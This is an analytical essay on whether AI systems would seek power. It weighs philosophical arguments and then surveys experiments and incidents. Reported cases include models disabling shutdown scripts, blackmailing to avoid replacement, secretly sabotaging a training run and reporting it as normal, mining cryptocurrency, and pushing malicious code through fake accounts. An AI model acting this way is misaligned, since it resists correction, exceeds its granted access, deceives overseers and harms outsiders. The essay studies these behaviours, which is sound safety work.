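People who build AI systems know something about the systems' goals. Bostrom describes two other ways to predict what a system will do. If its designers can reliably give it a chosen goal, they can expect it to pursue that goal. If it is a detailed copy of a human brain, it may inherit the person's motives. A language model isn't a copy of anyone, but its developers choose much of its training, test its behavior and change what they don't like.

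This information can be much more useful than a count of possible goals. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects more strongly that the number of shuffled goals favoring an action is weak evidence of which goals training is likely to produce. Tarsney himself doesn't claim that real AI systems will have goals that are close to random.

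The two methods can be combined. Suppose developers are 90% confident that training has given a system a goal that makes it accept shutdown, and they have no idea what its goal would be if training failed. If they apply the 5/6 figure from the hallway example to the other 10%, the chance that the system avoids shutdown is 10% × 5/6, or about 8%. Better training would reduce the 10%. Counting goals affects only the 5/6, which is the chance that the system avoids shutdown if training failed.

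Even then, failed training is unlikely to produce a random goal. The faulty goal may still include some concern for people, which would make the 5/6 too high. The figure could also be too low. A developer who rewards a system for finishing long tasks despite obstacles may select for persistence, and a persistent system has more reason to keep itself running than one with a random goal.

Predictions from training depend on tests and past behavior that may not carry over to new situations. The argument from convergence is most useful where that evidence is scarcest, such as when a system first has a real opportunity to gain great power. People can use the argument to identify which opportunities to watch, but not to predict exactly what the system will do with them. As Bostrom points out, a superintelligent agent might pursue a predictable instrumental goal by a method nobody had thought of.

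## Does the usefulness of power mean that AI systems would seek enough of it to disempower people?

An AI system could find power useful without wanting much of it. It might want a few more servers but not control of a government. The argument for existential risk depends on AI systems seeking so much power, and harming people so much in the process, that nearly everyone permanently loses control of their future.

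In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, from June 2026, Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

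In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that if something is useful for a wide range of goals, many agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money up to a point, since he hopes to be paid a salary every month. Far fewer people seek great power in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks total control of the world. Most people would find it unappealing even if they could have it.

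The robber in this example gets away with it, so fear of prison can't explain why Thorstad stays honest. He has several goals, and the robbery would damage some of them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that stories about AI takeover tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, while real agents make trade-offs. Hungry people, for example, eat without restraint and remember that they want to lose weight once they are less hungry. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries. A state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, because it may care at least a little about their people.

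A system that cares a little about people might still disempower them, though. Suppose the grid system counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 units, and its goal is worth at most 100 units, reached when town A has all the electricity it can use. Taking over the world would then lose the system far more than it gained. But if the goal has no upper limit, and every extra megawatt adds a unit, the system would take over once the world's resources could supply more than 1,000 extra megawatts, even though it cares about people just as much as before. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping. He uses the term catastrophic underweighting for a system that gives far too little weight to disempowerment to begin with, such as 50 units in this example.

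The argument for existential risk works only if misalignment is about this severe. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some faulty goals and that developers will miss some of them, but he denies that anyone has shown the faults will be this bad.

### What the theorems leave out

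Some researchers have tried to fill this gap with mathematics. Thorstad focuses on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which compares actions by counting how many shuffled versions of a goal favor each one. He raises three challenges to it.

His challenge, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorem supports a different claim from the one the argument needs. It shows that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but an agent could do both and then just play chess. A defender might reply that an agent keeps its options open by taking resources from people, who could otherwise interfere, but removing people could also reduce its options by leaving fewer other agents to interact with. A defender might also point out that the theorem is about power, but "power" there means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent that only wanted to save the whales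 would seek that too.

This challenge succeeds against anyone who uses the theorem to predict human disempowerment, because Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to taking others' resources. The challenge is weaker against the concern about correcting AI systems, because a system that resists shutdown is harder to fix even if it does nothing else to gain power.

Thorstad next argues that a threat isn't very serious if engineers can easily remove it. In the hallway example, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 95 states and the two rooms have five places, the agent has 100 places where it could end up, and a very patient agent enters Dreamland under 95% of the possible rankings of those places by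 reward. By this reasoning, developers could make most agents safe by adding enough harmless states.

A real system would presumably notice that these states are much alike, and Thorstad has sympathy for that reply. But if adding 94 states of the same kind shouldn't change the prediction, it's hard to see why counting states was a good way to predict shutdown avoidance. Dreamland is therefore a poor safety measure, but it is a good criticism because it shows that the count depends on how someone chooses to divide the world into states. A defender could answer that the world can vary in many more ways outside the shutdown state, and that goals might be about those differences. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about goals, which counting states was supposed to make unnecessary.

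The last challenge, motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on the goal it has and not on shuffled versions of that goal. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped those values, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping would rank first in only 6 of the 24 possible orders of the four options. Yet having more crimes available doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values weren't chosen at random from those orders.

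How well this comparison applies to AI depends on how reliably training produces decent values. Thorstad argues that even with training data that is far from perfect, a superintelligent system could conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. If training often fails in ways that developers can't see, an AI system's good values would depend more on luck than Thorstad's do. The theorem can't settle this because it doesn't model training.

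### How strong are the tendencies?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires really are random, and asks what she would probably do.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between having something and pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the delivery.

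Gallow's model gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. A world includes what Sia does as well as what results, so she can care about both. An observer expects the same number for every world, thinks each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as below it, and learns nothing about one world's number from another's. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either action in any single choice between two, even if one keeps her alive and the other destroys her.

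Three tendencies appear when Sia has more actions to choose from or makes several choices in a row. One is toward actions that leave less to chance. An action that leads to a known world could have a very high or very low value to her. If an action could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its value is the average of their values, which tends to be less extreme. Suppose she can choose one certain action or either of two such gambles. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she chooses the certain action about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%. The figure for the certain action could never exceed 50%, because she has only an even chance of preferring it to any one gamble.

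Gallow sees no reason to think that getting resources or technology leaves less to chance. Sia might leave more to chance by making herself smarter, because she doesn't know what a smarter version of herself would choose.

She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will later choose between A and B, and a change to her desires would make her choose A. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two worlds she now prefers. If she changes them, she gets a single third world. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

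The remaining tendency is toward choices that lead to more choices. If Sia can take one of five prizes as they come up, one each day, she takes the first only about one time in five. This tendency can work against survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to stay safe, because most of the plans begin with playing.

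Gallow finds no general tendency toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". For example, a person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on instrumental convergence, concedes that their strength is still an open question.

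Gallow and Tarsney consider different kinds of agents, which may explain why Gallow's result on survival seems to conflict with Tarsney's. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's agent, Sia, might prefer being destroyed to surviving and doing nothing. An AI system may be closer to Tarsney's agents if developers train it only for results, and closer to Sia if they also train it to care about how it behaves.

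Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set Gallow's objection aside because he mostly analyzes single choices, while dangerous power-seeking would involve a series of them. They add that what he writes about series of choices doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. Their dismissal seems too quick, since the roulette game is a series of choices in which survival is the disfavored option.

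### Do language models understand too much to pursue crude goals?

Thorstad's doubts about severe misalignment rest partly on how well language models already understand people. Older AI systems learned their goals from numerical rewards and often learned the wrong ones. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes a system whose trainers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over. Another learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. When it moved to a place with plenty of keys, it pursued the keys as well as the chests.

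A language agent, by contrast, is a program built around a language model that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, which the model reads and updates. In a simulated town called Smallville, an agent named Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading other residents to vote for him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that someone can simply tell such an agent to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and it will know that flipping a brick over doesn't count. People can also tell it not to harm anyone, and they can read its plans.

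Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Carlsmith's probabilities to illustrate how much this could matter. His figures for the last four premises imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe if people build artificial general intelligence. That chance falls to about 0.05% when they divide by ten his probabilities that alignment is hard and that power-seeking grows into disempowerment, and halve his probability of high-impact power-seeking. If they instead halve the first two probabilities and cut the third by a quarter, it falls to about 1.9%.

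These estimates assume that agents will keep working much as they did in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that even if the language model inside an agent might develop its own goals, it would have little opportunity to pursue them, because nobody would tell it that its outputs were controlling an agent and it wouldn't know how the agent worked. Developers now train language models to act as agents, reward them for completing tasks, and tell them which tools they can use. The model therefore usually knows that its outputs have effects, and numerical rewards again help shape what it pursues.

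As Bostrom pointed out, a system can also understand a value without acting on it. One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that explained how to steal without getting caught. Its developers had trained it to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it seemed to have learned to be helpful whether or not the question was harmless. It could probably have answered this way even if it understood that people disapprove of theft.

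Thorstad (2024) treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his argument. He thinks there is good evidence that existing models can reproduce many human moral judgments. He writes that anyone who claims superintelligent agents won't care about the reasons against disempowering humanity must argue for that claim rather than assume it.

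An AI system that understands what people want is easier to train to care about it, but is also better at appearing to care. The understanding that language models show is therefore good evidence against scenarios in which an AI system ruins the world by misreading an order, but weak evidence against those in which it understands the order and wants something else.

### When power is cheap

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith considered the objection that most people aren't especially hungry for power. He replied that their restraint depends partly on their circumstances. They have roughly the same abilities as the people around them, they face laws and social pressure, and many ways of gaining power would violate their ethics. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, but they don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company because the effort isn't worth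 it to them.

Carlsmith's example of picking up a check is compatible with Thorstad's example of robbing a bank. The first shows that people will take power when it is easy, and the second shows that some will refuse it when taking it wrongs others. Picking up the check harms nobody, while robbing the bank harms people even if it is easy. If an AI system became far more capable than everyone else, taking control might be as easy as crossing the street, but it would do much more harm than a robbery. Whether the system would refuse depends on whether it has anything like Thorstad's scruples.

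Gallow adds that even if a superintelligent agent could easily take over, doing so might still have drawbacks for it. Those drawbacks depend on what the agent wants, so anyone who claims they would be small is already assuming something about its desires. If Sia loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. But if she wants to calculate as many digits as possible, the extra hardware could easily be worth a short break.

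Carlsmith accepts that an AI system could see that power would serve its goals and still never consider seeking it. An advanced version of the grid system might plan cleverly to supply town A but never consider any plan that involved hacking or resisting. Training might encourage this, since developers will penalize power-seeking whenever they see it, and Carlsmith writes that it would be great news if such systems proved easy to build. But avoiding such plans seems to Carlsmith like "a delicate dance", because the system would have an accurate model of what power could do for its goal and would have to ignore that part of the model every time it made a plan.

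Ben Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that people already do something similar, because they rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want. Carlsmith replied that murder usually wouldn't get people what they want, given their other values and the likely consequences. He expects people to consider it much more often when it would. If he is right, a habit of ignoring an option is most reliable when the agent wouldn't choose it anyway. Developers would then do better to give an AI system goals that count against taking power than to rely on it never thinking of doing so.

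### How much power would be enough?

The usefulness of power doesn't settle how much of it a system would seek. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary, Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, and that acquiring extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than acquiring a moderate amount. A specialized method might also work better than seeking power.

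Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the answer depends on the goal. A person can achieve a closed-ended goal, such as "have fun tonight", with a little money and a free evening. An open-ended goal, such as "maximize pleasure", has no limit in time or space, so more power would keep helping. They expect companies to have strong incentives to build AI systems with open-ended goals. They also point out that having a better method doesn't rule out using another, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

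The open-ended version of the grid system's goal supports their argument, since it led the system to accept the loss of 1,000 units. But the system did so because its goal allowed any harm to people if the gain was large enough. If it had ruled out taking control from people, whatever the gain, an open-ended goal wouldn't have changed its choice.

Another objection is that advanced AI might follow a collection of competing habits instead of pursuing a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that advanced systems would still plan because planning is so useful, and that training selects habits that work, which could include seeking power. They claim only that the argument from convergence is credible, and they concede that systems that follow habits or have closed-ended goals may be less likely to seek extreme power.

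They also offer a reason for caution that doesn't depend on convergence. If people learned that superintelligent extraterrestrials were on their way to Earth, they wouldn't feel safe just because every theory about the visitors' goals was flawed. This is a good reason not to build powerful systems with unknown goals, but it gives no reason to think that such systems would do harm by seeking power in particular, since the visitors might start out with all the power they needed.

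### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith claimed in 2021 that if an advanced AI system plans in pursuit of a faulty goal, people should expect it "in general and by default" to seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations. In his February 2025 essay, he sets out three groups of conditions for this kind of behavior, which he calls going rogue.

- The agency conditions are that the system can make plans, that its plans actually drive what it does, that it follows them through, and that it considers plans that involve going rogue.
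- The motivation conditions are that the system cares about the results of its actions, and over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to hack into more computers.
- The incentive condition is that going rogue is the system's best option overall, by its own standards.

Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet or nearly meet the agency and motivation conditions, because they want AI that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a business. He finds the case for the incentive condition much less clear, even for superintelligent agents. Whether that condition holds depends on how much the system wants the power, how likely it is to succeed, how bad it would find failure, what methods it would use, and what its best alternative is.

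He illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will still have to leave her old life and go on the run. Suppose she values success at 80, failure at 0 and keeping her job at 50. Lying and stealing bother her enough to subtract 20 from the value of the theft, whether or not it succeeds.

| Case | Value of stealing | Value of keeping her job |
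|---|---|---|
| Even chance of success | 40 − 20 = 20 | 50 |
| Certain success | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 |
| Certain success, but her scruples are twice as strong | 80 − 40 = 40 | 50 |
| The same strong scruples, but she finds a method that bothers her only a quarter as much | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 |

She has a use for the money in every row, but she steals in only two. In the third row she is like Thorstad, who wouldn't rob the bank even if he could get away with it.

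Carlsmith uses these conditions to explain why the older arguments seemed so simple. They usually concerned an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage, one that could easily take over the world in many different ways. Such a system has little reason to worry about failure, and if it dislikes one method, it can probably find another that it minds less. It then has reason to take over as long as it prefers the result to its best alternative, so the argument needs only a weak form of instrumental convergence. Carlsmith thinks that if a system lacks this advantage, it is harder to argue from the usefulness of power to an attempt to take over.

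This leaves a much narrower claim than the original, that a system with a faulty goal will attempt a takeover only if its opportunities are good enough compared with its alternatives and scruples. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI progress were extremely fast, but he thinks people may well be able to avoid this. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader situation, in which people stay in control only because AI systems choose not to take over or because active efforts to restrict them succeed.

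A system with a decisive advantage that dislikes lying can look for a way to take over without lying. But if it dislikes people losing control of their future, even a decisive advantage doesn't help, because every successful takeover has that result. Thorstad's point about competing values therefore still applies to a system that could take over easily, provided that it cares enough about people keeping control.

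### How far expert estimates differ

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers to comment on a draft of his 2021 report and give their own probabilities. It published twelve of these reviews, ten of them before October 2022. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) the same questions and published their combined estimates from May 2023.

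The table below gives some of the results. Each probability for a single premise assumes that the earlier premises are true. Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts AI progress, and David Wallace is a philosopher.

| Source of estimate | Alignment is much harder | Some systems seek power with high impact | This disempowers nearly everyone | All six premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
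| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (May 2023) | 58% | 25% | 5% | 1% |

Eleven of the twelve reviewers gave a separate figure for high-impact power-seeking, ranging from 10% to 95%. The median was 65%, the same as Carlsmith's own. The engineer gave a low figure out of optimism that early warnings would lead people to fix the problem before it did great damage. Wallace gave a high figure but wasn't pessimistic overall, partly because he saw only a 10% chance that advanced planning systems would be feasible by 2070.

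Thorstad, a critic of instrumental convergence, gave his 30% estimate on the condition that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He gave that condition a probability of one in a thousand. In his later papers, he likewise accepts that a severely misaligned system might seek power but doubts that developers would build one. Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that the superforecasters' lower estimates had moved him only somewhat, because the arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him.

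The same new evidence could change some people's minds more than others'. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that asked people worried about AI and skeptics which future developments would most change their minds. The worried group's top answers tended to concern alignment and research on it, while the skeptics' tended to concern new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

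## What have experiments and incidents shown about power-seeking in AI systems?

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), written for AI Impacts, drew on published work and interviews with six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk. Hadshar rated the theoretical case for power-seeking "relatively strong" and the empirical evidence "currently weak". Many AI systems had exploited badly specified goals, as the boat in the race did, but Hadshar knew of no convincing case of an AI system seeking power, apart from some agents in toy environments.

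Most of the evidence from language models consisted of what they wrote about themselves. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues asked models about acquiring resources, protecting their goals and being shut down. Larger models and models with more training on human feedback more often expressed a desire for power or a desire to avoid shutdown. Hadshar pointed out that stating a willingness to seek power is different from attempting it, and that a model may give such an answer only because its training data contains similar text. Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers interviewed, suspected that models at the time weren't goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking.

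### Three readings of the same behavior

Models now work as agents for hours at a time, with tools and sometimes internet access, so researchers can watch what they do instead of asking them. But the same behavior, such as stealing a password, can have very different explanations.

The model may have sought the access because access is useful, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts (power as a means). It may instead have been trying to finish an assigned task, and the password was the next obstacle (task completion). Or the situation may have resembled stories in which an AI system goes bad, and the model continued the story (imitation).

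Seeking power as a means to a goal overlaps with trying to complete a task, because an assigned task is itself a goal that power can help achieve. By Carlsmith's definition, stealing a password to finish a task counts as misaligned power-seeking if the theft comes from a problem with the system's objectives. What the agent does afterward matters more for existential risk. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task has no use for the password once the task is done, but one that values access for its possible later uses has a reason to keep it, hide it and gain more.

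Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the situation and watching whether the behavior changes too:

| Change | Power as a means | Task completion | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted way to finish the task appears | Uses it, but may keep what it has gained | Uses it and drops the rest | Little change |
| People say clearly that stopping matters more than finishing | May still resist | Stops | Depends on whether the story still fits |
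| The dramatic details go, the incentives stay | Little change | Little change | Happens much less |
| The dramatic details stay, but there is nothing to gain | Happens much less | Happens much less | Little change |

A single case rarely matches one column exactly, and a model could do the same thing for more than one of these reasons.

### Shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of easy math problems on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow itself to be shut down. Without that instruction, it disabled the script far more often.

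Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that Palisade's instructions were ambiguous. They asked the model to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the models they tested stopped resisting. This result matches the task-completion prediction in the second row of the table.

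Palisade then tried clearer instructions on a wider range of models. Resistance varied with the wording but didn't always disappear, and in some configurations a model sabotaged the shutdown in as many as 97% of runs. Models were also more likely to resist when told in the prompt that they would never run again.

This last result is hard to explain by task completion alone, because whether the model ever runs again doesn't affect whether it finishes this set of math problems. A model that valued its own future would respond to the warning, but so would one imitating a story, since people in films tell doomed computers things like "you will never run again." A test could distinguish these explanations by giving the same information in dull administrative language. The models in these tests gained only more time on a few problems, so the tests provide evidence about resistance to correction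 but very little about the pursuit of greater power.

### Blackmail and sabotage in staged companies

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in higher-stakes scenarios. In the best-known one, a model managing email at a fictional company read that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

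If the model wanted to keep running, the blackmail was an attempt to keep power. But the emails gave the model a motive, a secret and a deadline, and left it few other ways to save itself. A model trained on a lot of fiction could easily recognize how such a story usually goes. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but their goals didn't conflict with the company's. Bostrom argues that software has much less reason to protect itself in that case, because its successor can pursue the same goal. This result therefore fits imitation, or valuing survival for its own sake, better than it fits seeking power as a means to another goal.

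The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This seems to be evidence against the reading that it was only playing a part, since one might expect it to do that more freely when it thought nobody could get hurt. However, a model that suspects a test also has a reason to behave well, whatever it would do otherwise, so the difference doesn't rule out any of the three readings.

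Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They imagined situations in which an agent could do harm, had another AI system simulate each one, and then read the transcripts.

One scenario is set in a fictional research project at Google DeepMind, where the team plans to train away some of a model's internal representations of its own introspection. Records in the agent's workspace show that it has already objected twice, that the project lead has restricted its posting permissions, and that the decision is final. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the agent, reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, who would just restart it, and that the key was "to intervene subtly". It planted a file that made the training run do nothing, let the run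 finish, and reported that it had gone normally. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions about the run.

Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did. But open interventions were common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the run in 13 of 20 cases and told the team.

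Gemini was trying to stop one training run it objected to. The team had already given it control of the computers, so it needed no new access and didn't try to get any. In the terms used here, it misused delegated power. The incident is relevant to power-seeking because people had overruled the agent, and it secretly made their decision ineffective. An agent willing to undermine people's decisions about another model's training might also undermine their decisions about its own.

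Imitation is a plausible alternative explanation here too. Lynch and colleagues wrote the objections attributed to Gemini, along with a system prompt that called it the team's "de facto technical lead", so it may have been behaving as that character would. They also warn against reading the rates as a ranking of models, because they developed this scenario partly by trying versions of it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. By contrast, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models and found no confirmed case of research sabotage. The two results are compatible, because a deliberate search can turn up a failure that is rare in general.

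Agents also sometimes pressure people outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe a case where a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Getting the code accepted was a minor goal, but the agent tried to achieve it by damaging his reputation.

### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

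The blackmail and sabotage scenarios do not explain where such behavior comes from. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers showed one way it could arise from ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also started to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of runs.

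The researchers also repeated the training with slightly different instructions, which told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but most of the other misconduct went away. This is some evidence against reading the original result as the first sign of power-seeking, although a model that pursues high scores would benefit from weakening tools that could catch it cheating.

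The incentives were the same in both versions, because a working detector could expose the cheating either way. The versions differed in what cheating implied about the model. The most natural explanation is that the model had learned from its training text that those who cheat tend to do other bad things, and behaved accordingly once it had cheated. This is a kind of imitation, but it is more worrying than retelling a science fiction plot because it doesn't depend on a contrived scenario and a developer could produce it by accident. A model that sabotages a detector because it has come to act like a villain is also no easier to correct than one that does so for a calculated reason.

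### Unprompted mining during training

The clearest report of an AI system acquiring resources unprompted came from a team training a coding agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team first learned of the problem from security alerts rather than training metrics. The agent had opened a hidden connection from one of the servers to an outside computer, which could have let someone get around the firewall, and had used some of the graphics chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. None of its prompts had asked for either. The team called these behaviors "instrumental side effects" of the trial-and-error training that taught the agent to use tools.

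Money and outside access help with many goals, so the case looks like what Omohundro predicted. The mining is hard to explain as an attempt to complete the task, because it uses up computing power and wouldn't help an agent fix a bug. But it isn't obvious that the mining was a means to anything else. An agent that mined to get money would probably keep track of the proceeds, protect them and eventually spend them. Mining software is also one of the most common things that intruders install on badly secured servers. Many descriptions of this are online, and an agent trying out commands could reproduce the steps without any plan for the coins.

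So it is clearer that the agent acquired an instrumentally useful resource than that it did so for instrumental reasons. The episode does show that an agent in training can take resources its developers didn't offer it, and that the developers may find out from their security systems rather than their training metrics.

### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test AI agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, inside a network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the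 other two in a single run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and decided it could get in through a piece of open-source software. It submitted malicious code to a project run by a developer uninvolved in the test. It created several fake identities to press him to accept the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer refused the change. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent kept trying until it ran out of its token budget.

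AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

One detail fits the idea of power as a means to an end better than the rest. An agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Resources begin to accumulate when they outlast the run that created them, as these accounts did, although the agents used them to look for the same flag.

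Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later reconstructed the worst run for AISI, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far, so the researchers could edit the summary and see what changed. They inserted up to 16 statements saying or implying that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements.

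The researchers then added a section telling the agent not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Knowing about the harm had made no difference, but ordering it not to attack usually worked. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent that is intent on finishing its task and doesn't care much who gets hurt, more than from one that has decided to resist control. The three failures are still disturbing because the order was explicit.

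Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming, on very thin evidence, that the developer was simulated. For example, it inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of invalid argument like this, and every one supported continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was most likely to complete the task, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

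To test whether other models would do the same, researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Off limits or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
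| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Off limits or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Off limits or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Off limits or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Off limits or harmful |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever attacked, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it didn't expect an attack to work. A more capable version with the same disposition could attack more often, and the two later OpenAI models in the table did so. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the hardest to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought there was no real target.

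### Money, accounts and access in other incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight of those nine runs and found that in six, the model had repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer it was running on. Guessing passwords is an attempt to gain access that nobody had granted. It doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's statement that no agent tried to break out of its test environment, because an agent may seek extra rights on its own machine without trying to leave it.

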